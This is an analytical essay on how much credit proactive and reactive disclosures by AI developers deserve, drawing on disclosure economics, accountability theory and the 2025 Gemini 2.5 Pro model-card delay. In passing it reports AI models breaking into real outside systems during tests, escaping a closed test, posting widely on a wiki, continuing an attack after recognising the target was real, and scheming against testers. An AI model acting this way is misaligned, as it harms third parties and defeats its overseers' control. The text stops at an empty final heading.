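# Proactive and reactive disclosure by AI developers, and how much each should count

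## What AI developers disclose, and the ways a disclosure comes about

AI developers publish a good deal about how their models can fail. They describe tests in system cards and red-team reports, set out their rules in safety frameworks, and write up failures in incident reports. They publish some of this on their own initiative, some after a leak, a press inquiry or a victim's complaint, and some because a law requires it.

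Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company had found the break-ins by searching its own logs. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Google confirmed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, in tests that the same contractor ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that The Wall Street Journal had reported the incidents first. The contractor said that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

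The public learned similar facts from both companies, but whether the two disclosures deserve the same credit depends on what kind of document each is, what prompted it, and who could question it.

### The documents

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a structured document to accompany a machine-learning model. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on information policy, lists the usual contents in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) as intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses, performance measurements, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters, monitoring and usage rules around the model. Companies use the two names loosely. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues found in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic issue system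 cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve the same purpose.

A card for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, covers much more than the 2019 template. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered capabilities and limits, safety tests before and after release, and evaluations by two outside organisations, METR and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 had long sections on red-teaming and on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. In 2026 Anthropic's card for its Mythos 5 model included two benchmarks that measure whether a model can find unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has also used its cards to report cases of misbehaviour it had been collecting, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. So a 2026 card covers, roughly, what the model could do if misused, how it behaves under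 attack, how it misbehaves without being asked to, what safeguards are in place, and what outside testers found.

The developer writes the model card for its own product and decides what to include. A reader with access to the released model can repeat some of the tests, but not those the developer ran on a version without safeguards, and cannot tell how many tests went unreported. Meta's first LLaMA card listed the sources of its training data with percentages, while the LLaMA 2 card named no specific sources. It is hard for outsiders to tell what such an omission means or, in NTIA's phrase, to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

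Model cards provide some evidence of what developers leave out when they choose what to disclose. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 43 requirements, drawn mostly from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results. Six gave a risk assessment, and none described security measures against outside attack. The cards covered models that anyone can download from a sharing platform, so the counts may not apply to frontier products.

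In red-teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. The write-up is often part of the system card, so it has the same author and the same limits. Occasionally an outsider writes up the tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour (conduct that the developer did not intend) on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI published its own. A competitor has less reason than the developer to flatter a model, but these two had agreed to the exercise beforehand, and each knew that the other was about to publish its findings.

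A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them, so it is closer to a promise than to a report. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework is useful as evidence mostly because outsiders can check the developer's later conduct against it, though the developer can also change its approach. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI said it needs a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

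Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment, including near misses. The developer usually writes the report, but a victim or an evaluator can too. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of a closed test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's newer, standardised reports are to state what happened, how the company discovered it and what harm followed.

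Such a report is hard for outsiders to check. Existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, and public data doesn't include a model's written reasoning or browsing history. The developer holds those records, so an outsider can check the report only against logs the developer shares or traces left on other parties' machines.

### Five routes to publication

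A developer can publish any of these documents proactively, reactively or under compulsion, listed here from most to least voluntary. A disclosure is *proactive* if the developer publishes before any outsider has revealed the matter, is about to reveal it, or can compel its disclosure. It is *reactive* if a leak, a press inquiry, a victim's report or a public complaint has exposed the matter or is about to, and *compelled* if a law, regulator, court or subpoena requires it.

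| Route | What comes before publication | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Nothing from outside | Proactive |
| Prompted by a peer | Another company discloses a similar problem | Proactive |
| In expectation of exposure | A journalist, researcher or victim prepares to go public | Reactive |
| After exposure | An outsider has gone public | Reactive |
| Required by law | An authority or a statute demands the information | Compelled |

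The exchange of test results between Anthropic and OpenAI looks unprompted. Anthropic's search of its logs was less proactive, since it began two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A disclosure that follows such a search earns the company credit for looking, but also raises the question of why it hadn't looked earlier.

Expectation of exposure is the hardest route to recognise, because a reporter's questions are private until one side mentions them. Google's confirmation is a borderline case between this route and disclosure after exposure, the row beneath it. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reported that the company made nothing public until the Wall Street Journal sent inquiries. A clearer case of disclosure after exposure occurred earlier the same month, when researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts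 they had found on a dormant German software wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Some announcements are partly proactive and partly reactive. On 16 September OpenAI released reports on six incidents, together with a framework for publishing more of them. No outsider had reported the six, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted, so disclosing them was proactive. The framework was a reactive change of practice, because OpenAI had promised it eleven days earlier, when it admitted its silence about the wiki.

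OpenAI described the step as voluntary. "There's currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The description is fair, but "voluntary" means only that no legal duty applied, whereas "proactive" means that nobody else was about to reveal the matter. A company that answers a leak with a full and candid statement may have no duty to answer, but its statement is still reactive. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Those acknowledgements were reactive, though they may well have been voluntary.

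A voluntary scheme also leaves the decision to the developer. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams sort it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no target. There are decent reasons for going slower, since an early report can expose a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, but it means that the cases in which outsiders have the largest stake have no stated target for publication.

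### Telling those affected and telling the public

A developer can disclose an incident by notifying the affected party or an authority, or by publishing it for everyone. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but published nothing until the newspaper called. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days before it published. A developer could also publish first, in which case a victim would learn of a break-in from the news.

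Notification lets a victim change its passwords and look for damage, while publication also lets others act, including developers with the same fault. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published, and presumably would not have done so if OpenAI had only messaged Hugging Face privately. Some information should still go only to an authority. NTIA gives the example of details about large training runs, which a developer might give to the government in confidence. But if a developer only notifies a victim or an authority, however promptly, the public has nothing to assess.

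A developer may learn of an incident some time after it happens, so the date of the incident does not show how long the developer waited to disclose it. The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents took place in October 2025, eleven months before publication, yet *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour that the company had observed in the last six months. OpenAI may have discovered the October case only in the spring, or the description may be imprecise. The delay between discovery and disclosure could therefore be eleven months or much less.

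### Why publication is not yet accountability

Much of the literature on AI has borrowed a definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. It is stricter than the usage of companies and commentators, who often treat disclosure and accountability as the same thing. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a regulator. The forum may question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences as a result. People who have been harmed can also be a forum, since according to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), anyone harmed by blameworthy action almost always has a claim to demand explanations.

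A system card or an incident report supplies the explanation that accountability requires, but the rest has to come from elsewhere and often does not. Bovens also requires that the forum can interrogate the actor and challenge the adequacy of the information, a condition that *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) lists separately from the duty to inform. Readers of a system card have no such power, because the developer may ignore their questions. *LAAF* (2026) divides accountability into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that it exists only when all five are present. OpenAI itself says the industry has no explicit disclosure standards, so at least one element is missing even when a company publishes a lot.

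The obligation in Bovens's account can be informal, so a newspaper that already has the facts can act as a weak forum: it can ask questions, print the answers and damage a reputation. Google responded to the Wall Street Journal but declined to name the affected companies or the version of Gemini. An outside evaluator with access to the logs can ask better questions, but it usually works at the developer's invitation and cannot impose penalties. NTIA seems about right to call disclosure an "input" to accountability, since a forum has little to question without it, and to rate disclosure at the company's discretion below standard, regular disclosure.

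### Two questions about weight

The accountability weight of a disclosure, or how much it should count, depends on what the document proves about the facts and about the developer. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens draws a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism that can call the organisation to account. Praise for a company's openness concerns the virtue and doesn't establish whether the company's account is true.

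How much a disclosure establishes about the facts depends largely on its scope and on independent support. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The reports are good evidence that those instances happened, but almost no evidence of a rate. Anthropic stated that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, which allows a rough estimate of the rate if the search was sound.

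A disclosure can be evidence both about what happened and about whether the developer is trustworthy, and the two assessments can differ. Judging the developer depends on when it knew, whom it told, and whether somebody else was about to disclose the matter. In the wiki episode, the facts are unusually solid because the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history without relying on OpenAI's word, so the company's acknowledgement added little to them. As evidence of trustworthiness, the acknowledgement counts against OpenAI, since Reuters had reported, in an article carried by CNA, that company officials knew of the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That is an argument about the threshold for disclosure and should be considered as one. By contrast,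 a system card that volunteers a bad test result is evidence in the developer's favour, though the result itself may rest only on the developer's word.

Claims within a single disclosure can deserve different weight. Anthropic admitted that one of its models continued an attack after recognising that the target was real, which is easier to believe because the admission predictably harms the company. Anthropic also judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement favours the company, and testing it would require an outside reviewer with access to the transcripts.

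## What the timing of a disclosure tells the reader

A developer usually learns of a problem before outsiders do, and for a time it can choose whether to publish. Either choice is evidence about the developer. Since around 1980, economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when an informed party stays silent. Their basic result, called unraveling, is that outsiders take silence as bad news, so everyone except the worst-placed party prefers to disclose. AI developers plainly do not disclose everything, so the conditions the result depends on matter more here than the result itself.

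### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. If the seller announces "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, so the seller might as well give the exact number.

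The same reasoning works when outsiders start from an average. Suppose five developers have each tested an AI model for safety, and customers who knew the results would pay 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for the models. Customers know these values but not which developer's model has which value.

1. If all five stay silent, customers offer the average, 30. The developers worth 40 and 50 can do better by publishing, so they publish.
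2. The silent developers are now worth 10, 20 and 30, and customers offer 20. The developer worth 30 publishes.
3. Customers offer the remaining two 15, and the developer worth 20 publishes.
4. Only the developer worth 10 is still silent, and customers can work out what it is worth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot misstate them. Both proofs depend on some strong assumptions:

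- The informed party cannot lie, because outsiders can check any statement afterwards at no cost.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Outsiders know that the party has the information and can tell when it is holding some back. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- Outsiders are sceptical enough to assume the worst, and the party always gains when they think better of it.

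Grossman's result does not depend on reputation. He assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to hide something, and the seller still disclosed. He wanted to know whether a law that requires disclosure adds anything to a law against lying, and found that under his assumptions it does not.

AI disclosures don't meet these conditions well. A reader cannot check most of the claims in a system card, and nobody outside the company knows how many incidents its logs contain. Grossman also considered products whose quality buyers cannot check. A seller can then offer a warranty against some visible failure, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will doubt the quality of a product that comes with less than full cover. A safety framework is a little like a warranty, but on its own it doesn't commit the developer to pay anybody when the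 model fails, so a careless developer has much less reason not to publish one.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his most favourable results, and a sensible buyer assumes that each omitted result is no better than the worst reported one. If a developer runs twenty tests and puts five in its system card, the lowest scoring 80, the reader should assume that the other fifteen scored 80 or less. The reader can make that correction only if they know that the developer ran twenty tests.

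### Why companies stay silent anyway

Publishing can be expensive because a company may have to verify the information, and competitors, regulators or litigants may use it. Verrecchia's 1983 model of disclosure added a fixed cost of this kind. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates his model as a special case of a more general theory.

Suppose that publishing costs each of the five developers 12. The developer worth 50 would keep 38, more than the 30 that customers offer silent developers, so it publishes. That offer then falls to 25, and the developer worth 40 publishes too because it would keep 28. The offer falls again, to 20. The developer worth 30 would keep only 18 if it published, so it stays silent, and the unraveling stops with three of the five developers silent. Customers value those three correctly on average, but they undervalue the best and overvalue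 the worst.

Dye's 1985 model drops a different assumption, that outsiders know whether a company has anything to publish. Publishing is free. Suppose that only half of all developers have tested their models, and that an untested model is worth 30 on average. Tested developers worth 40 and 50 publish as before. Customers then offer a silent developer about 26, because it may never have run the tests, so the tested developer worth 30 publishes too. That lowers the offer to about 25.7. The tested developers worth 10 and 20 stay silent, and customers cannot tell them from developers with no results. If nine developers in ten had run the tests, the offer would fall to about 17 and only the tested developer worth 10 would stay silent.

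Dye's version seems to fit AI incidents better, since a company can nearly always claim not to have noticed one. It also suggests that if readers punish bad findings but not a failure to look, a developer may be better off never searching its logs, because it then has nothing to withhold.

Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two models by letting the cost of disclosure vary from company to company and assuming that outsiders cannot observe it. Let x be the value of the company's information, c its private cost of publishing, and P the price that outsiders give a silent company. The company publishes when x − c is at least P, and outsiders set P to the average value of the companies that stay silent:

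P = E(x | x < P + c)

If the cost c is the same for every company, this is Verrecchia's model. If c is zero for some companies and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's model. The infinite cost represents companies that have nothing to publish.

Companies often publish bad news, although both older models predict that no company ever publishes news below some threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues examined 19,060 firm-years of earnings data, in which managers could choose to forecast the next year's earnings, and found many forecasts that were worse than analysts expected. Their fitted coefficients imply that a company issues a forecast about 34% of the time when its earnings turn out as analysts expected, about 38% when earnings are one standard deviation better, and about 30% when they are one standard deviation worse. Bad news therefore makes disclosure only slightly less likely. Most of the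 variation in disclosure comes from costs that outsiders cannot see.

These numbers may not carry over to AI. A company's earnings come out eventually whether or not it issued a forecast, while an AI incident may never surface. The estimates also assume that the cost of disclosing is unrelated to how bad the news is, which is hard to believe for a break-in. When Bertomeu and colleagues relax that assumption, they can no longer determine the size of the cost from the data. The qualitative point probably still holds, though. A developer that publishes a bad incident may be unusually honest, or it may just have less to lose than a competitor that kept quiet.

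Unraveling can still happen when disclosure is costly. If very bad outcomes are fairly common, outsiders value silent companies so low that even one with poor news will pay to distinguish itself. The result also depends on what outsiders expect. In the example with a cost of 12, suppose customers had assumed from the start that a silent developer was worth 15. The developer worth 30 would then have published and kept 18, leaving only those worth 10 and 20 silent, and their average of 15 matches what customers assumed. So the same costs can support a stricter or a more lenient reading of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues favor the lenient one, arguing that silent companies could persuade outsiders to adopt it. A published standard might favor the stricter one, because if every developer had promised to report incidents within a fixed number of days, readers would have more reason to be suspicious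 when no report came.

Unraveling can also fail because full disclosure brings no reward. It requires at least one member of every silent group to gain by separating from the others. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study cases where nobody does. For example, a buyer who tells a monopolist the most she would pay will be charged that amount. They find that almost any amount of disclosure, from none to all, can be stable in such settings. A developer might be in a similar position if it told a regulator exactly how much extra safety work it could afford, and the regulator then demanded all of it.

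### How far silence should reassure

Incidents differ from product tests because the developer may not know that one happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance a developer had a serious incident in a given year and a 50% chance it detected the incident if there was one. Let d be the chance that it discloses an incident it has detected.

A reader who hears nothing could be in either of two situations. There may have been no incident, which has a probability of 0.7. Or there may have been one that the developer missed or withheld, which has a probability of 0.3(1 − 0.5d). The chance of an incident given silence is therefore

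0.3(1 − 0.5d) / [0.3(1 − 0.5d) + 0.7]

If the developer never discloses incidents, its silence carries no information and the reader's estimate stays at 30%. The estimate falls to about 20% if the developer discloses 80% of the incidents it detects, and only to about 18% if it discloses all of them, because it still fails to detect half of its incidents.

The table gives the chance of an incident after silence for developers with weaker and stronger detection.

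| Chance of detecting an incident | Discloses none | Discloses 80% | Discloses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 11% | 4% |

Silence from a perfectly honest developer with poor monitoring is almost no evidence that nothing went wrong, so a company's record of openness is reassuring only if there is also some reason to think it would notice an incident. The effect of silence on a reader's estimate depends only on the chance that the developer detects an incident multiplied by the chance that it then publishes it, so a reader can't infer from silence which of the two is low. A developer that detects half its incidents and publishes all of those leaves the reader with the same 18% probability that an incident occurred as one that detects them all and publishes half.

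Failing to detect an incident and failing to disclose it are different faults, and they become easier to tell apart when an outsider reveals an incident the developer had not disclosed. If the developer detects 50% of incidents and discloses 80% of those it detects, it probably missed this one, and the chance that it knew and said nothing is only about 17%. If it detects 90% and discloses the same share, that chance rises to about 64%. The better a developer's monitoring is, or the better the developer claims it is, the harder it is to attribute an undisclosed incident to ignorance.

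The date on which a developer first knew of an incident shows whether a late disclosure came from weak detection or from unwillingness to disclose. Weak detection calls for better monitoring and perhaps outside testers. If the developer knew and kept quiet, better monitoring would only give it more to withhold, so it needs a duty or an incentive to disclose. Anthropic's July break-ins, which the company found only by searching old logs, point to a failure of detection. OpenAI's silence about the German software wiki points to unwillingness, if Reuters is right about what the company's officials knew. But the date usually comes from the developer, and a developer that withheld an incident has a reason to give a later one. Internal messages, or the records of a victim who complained, are better evidence than the company's own report.

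### How well readers use partial information

In the theory, readers notice what is missing and think less of the company for it, but actual readers may not. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people choose between AI systems when they know only some of the relevant facts.

The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was a true but partial disclosure because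 a third of the lemons also had a high score. One further group, with nine lemons, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems, but did not make them significantly more willing to rely on AI. Each correct answer paid 30 coins. In the market with three lemons, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 more coins per set of ten decisions than those who saw only names. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons and 8 with nine, the last of which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain most likely shrank because a high score became a weaker sign of a good system. Seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good in the market with three lemons, compared with one of four in the market with nine.

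A favourable and truthful test result in a system card has the same weakness. How much it should reassure readers depends on how many unsafe models would also have passed the test, which the card seldom includes. However, more information helped only partly. Participants with full information earned about 91 coins more per set than those who saw only names, but they still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right nine times in ten.

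The researchers, not the sellers, decided what participants in the experiment would see, so no seller volunteered or hid bad news. The experiment is decent evidence on how people use partial information, but it does not show whether they trust a seller more for volunteering bad news.

### Four views of what timing is worth

One view is that a proactive disclosure deserves extra credit because candid and secretive developers behave differently before exposure and much the same afterwards. Suppose candid developers publish 90% of the incidents they detect, secretive ones publish 20%, and a reader initially thinks the two types equally likely. An unprompted report raises the chance that the developer is candid to about 82%. Once an outsider has made an incident public, nearly every developer publishes something. If the rates are then 95% and 90%, a report raises that chance only to 51%.

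This seems right, though the credit belongs to the developer and not to its account of the facts. The developer also deserves less credit than the calculation suggests, because it may have published because its disclosure costs were low, as Bertomeu and colleagues' results imply, and because some reports that look unprompted follow a private inquiry from a journalist or a victim.

Companies may also have a selfish reason to disclose first. Williams and colleagues (1993) and Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) studied "stealing thunder", the practice of revealing one's own bad news before somebody else can. If audiences think better of those who confess first, a well-advised company will do so whether or not it is usually candid. The audience's good opinion would then be a useful incentive for early disclosure, but poor evidence that the company had disclosed everything.

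A stricter view holds that only the content of a disclosure matters, whatever prompted it. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe to use gains nothing from learning that the developer had pure motives. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. It argues that rules on training data often require disclosures that do not serve the rules' own aims. For example, a developer may willingly state that its dataset contains personal information, but that does little to help someone who needs to search the dataset for a particular document.

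The argument would be decisive if readers could see that a disclosure was complete, but they usually can't. Timing therefore helps even a reader who cares only about the facts, because what prompted a document is a clue to what was probably left out. A company that publishes the results of a search it designed itself may have chosen a narrow search. A company that answers a newspaper has a reason to address what the newspaper knows and stop there. A reader should judge the facts mainly by the disclosure's content, but needs to know the circumstances to judge how much is missing.

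Reactive documents can be more reliable than proactive ones because outsiders already hold facts to check them against. Milgrom's salesman disclosed everything because the buyer could detect concealment, and an outsider with logs or deleted posts can detect at least some of a developer's concealment. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a trained model whether people consented to the use of their data, so the push to check a developer's claims may have to come from consumers, data workers or vendors who know the claims are wrong.

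Outsiders can check a reactive disclosure only against the facts they hold. A developer that knows what has leaked can write an account that agrees with the leak and omits everything else. Its statement then deserves high confidence on the leaked facts, where it adds little, and no more than the usual confidence on the rest. The check is stronger when the developer does not know how much the outsiders have, because they might be able to prove any omission.

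Pressure can also change how much companies write without changing what they know. Patten (1992) studied oil companies' environmental reporting after the Exxon Valdez spill. If reports grow longer after such a disaster, a reader cannot tell from their length whether the companies have found new problems or are just being asked more about old ones.

The last view is that credit for candour invites selective disclosure, because companies can win praise by confessing to small things. In the earlier calculation, an unprompted report raised the probability that a developer was candid from 50% to 82%. If secretive developers start publishing 70% of their minor incidents to collect the praise, an unprompted report of a minor incident raises it only to about 56%. Erlei and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, describe similar behaviour elsewhere. Makers of healthier foods tend to publish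 nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of worse ones often do not. Public ratings of health care led providers to select patients by risk, which can improve a provider's figures without improving its care.

The usual reply is that penalising candour encourages silence, and the disclosure models support this. In the example with five developers, two were willing to publish at a publication cost of 12. If critics' reactions raise the cost to 16, the developer worth 40 would keep only 24 by publishing, which is less than the silent price of 25, so it stops. The developers worth 10, 20 and 30 were already silent, so the extra penalty falls only on the two that had been publishing. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that a higher cost reduces disclosure in their general model, at least in the equilibrium they consider most plausible.

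I think the warning and the reply can both be right, because a reader can remain unimpressed by a disclosure without punishing the developer for it. A developer that admits one minor incident should rank slightly above a competitor that published nothing, and well below one that reports serious incidents, says how many runs it searched, and lets an outsider see the logs. Anthropic's count of the test runs it searched is worth more than a list of incidents alone, because a company that picked only its mildest cases would have to lie about the total or expose the gap. Regulators in other fields similarly reduce penalties for those who report themselves, without forgiving the underlying conduct.

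### Admissions that harm the company

People tend to believe a disclosure against interest, one that predictably harms whoever makes it. Hardly any developer would invent a failure that would drive away customers, so if a developer reports such a failure, it very probably happened. A developer's claim that its model passed a safety test is weak evidence, because a developer whose model failed might be tempted to say the same.

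The inference applies only to the part of a statement that harms the developer. It makes Anthropic's admission that a model continued a real attack more credible, but not the company's mild diagnosis of the cause. A small admission can also help hide a larger secret if readers stop asking questions after it.

Whether a disclosure is against a developer's interest depends on what would have happened without it. If a newspaper is about to print the story, admitting the incident may be the least damaging option left, and the admission no longer shows that the developer is willing to accept harm to its own interests. It is still good evidence that the incident happened, but weak evidence of candour.

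The inference fails more completely when the apparently damaging fact is also an advantage. Bertomeu and colleagues allow the cost of disclosure to be negative, as when a company discloses to signal its competitive strength and deter rivals. Alarming test results in AI can have the same effect. A report that a model can find unknown software vulnerabilities is a warning to a regulator, but an investor or a security company may read it as a sign that the model is very good. Even a report that a model schemed against its testers suggests that the model is somewhat sophisticated. The bad results disclosed voluntarily in the system card for Claude Opus 4 raise the question of whether they also made the model look more capable.

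A reader can partly separate the two kinds of result by asking who would think less of the company after reading about each one. Leaked customer data, a safeguard that never worked or a warning that managers ignored makes the company look incompetent to almost everyone and wouldn't help it sell more products, so the inference applies fully to those admissions. A developer could gain by exaggerating a dangerous ability, so the reader needs the same outside confirmation for that kind of result as for a flattering benchmark score, preferably from an evaluator who chose the tests.

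## System cards that came late or not at all in 2025

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

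In spring 2025, Google published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no report at all. Critics accused both companies of breaking their commitments. Whether they did depends partly on terms the White House left undefined.

### What the companies had promised

The commitment set no deadline, so a company could publish a report a day or a year after release and claim to have kept its promise. The text also did not define "significant" or "public release", which matters when a company opens a model to the public but calls it a preview.

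The commitment covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Nobody outside the companies was responsible for deciding which models qualified or for monitoring compliance. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments also did not explain how red-team results should affect release decisions. A company could therefore report alarming results accurately and still release the model.

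Google later made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help assess the risks of their models.

If a company promises to publish a report but sets no deadline, its silence is hardly more suspicious than if it had promised nothing, because it may still intend to publish the report later.

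### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), an evaluation by the security vendor Promptfoo. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, noted that the launch announcement did not mention safety. It also argued that the White House commitments clearly covered the model, since Google itself had called it state of the art. That seems right, because a company that advertises a model as the best available can hardly deny that it is ahead of the frontier.

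On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it. A week later, the company still had not published the report.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. Google's policy, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was to publish a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and to cover dangerous capabilities in separate reports. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson calling any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

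Under this policy, the full report isn't due until general availability, even if the public gets access earlier. But the preview seems to have been a public release already, since people were using it through Google's own products, with some limits, and Google was making it widely available to American college students.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He pointed out that it lacked key safety results, such as details of red-team attempts to get bioweapon instructions from the model. He thought that Google either had not finished its testing or was withholding the results until general availability. Unfinished testing would mean that Google had released a model whose risks it did not know, while withholding results would be a disclosure problem but perhaps not a safety problem. As in Dye's model of disclosure,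 outsiders could not tell which was true. Google's statement of 2 April favours the second explanation, though it rests on the company's word.

Bankston was also concerned about the plan to publish one full report per model family. Google might no longer report separately on versions it had adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

Google published a longer report in late June, three months after the launch. According to the MIT AI Agent Index, which records what developers disclose about their AI agents, Google reported that the model had not crossed its "critical capability levels" for cyberattacks, the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google also reported that the model was below its thresholds for the kind of reasoning that could support deception. These results are reassuring if the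 tests were good, but the tests were Google's own. The index found that Google mentioned external raters who help red-team the Gemini app but did not name them.

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, which the campaign group PauseAI published. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and objected to the lack of detail about external evaluations. It asked Google to:

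- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the exact dates of their tests.

Google replied in late August that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google was reacting to criticism and answered only part of the question that Fortune had asked in April, without giving the dates or results of the institute's tests.

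Google's lateness alone probably did not breach the White House commitment. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* acknowledged the argument that the commitment never required a card on release day, though it still found the delay concerning. Critics have a better case against the contents of the April card. The commitment called for reporting the safety evaluations conducted and the results of adversarial testing, and according to Bankston, the card was missing important parts of both.

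### GPT-4.1

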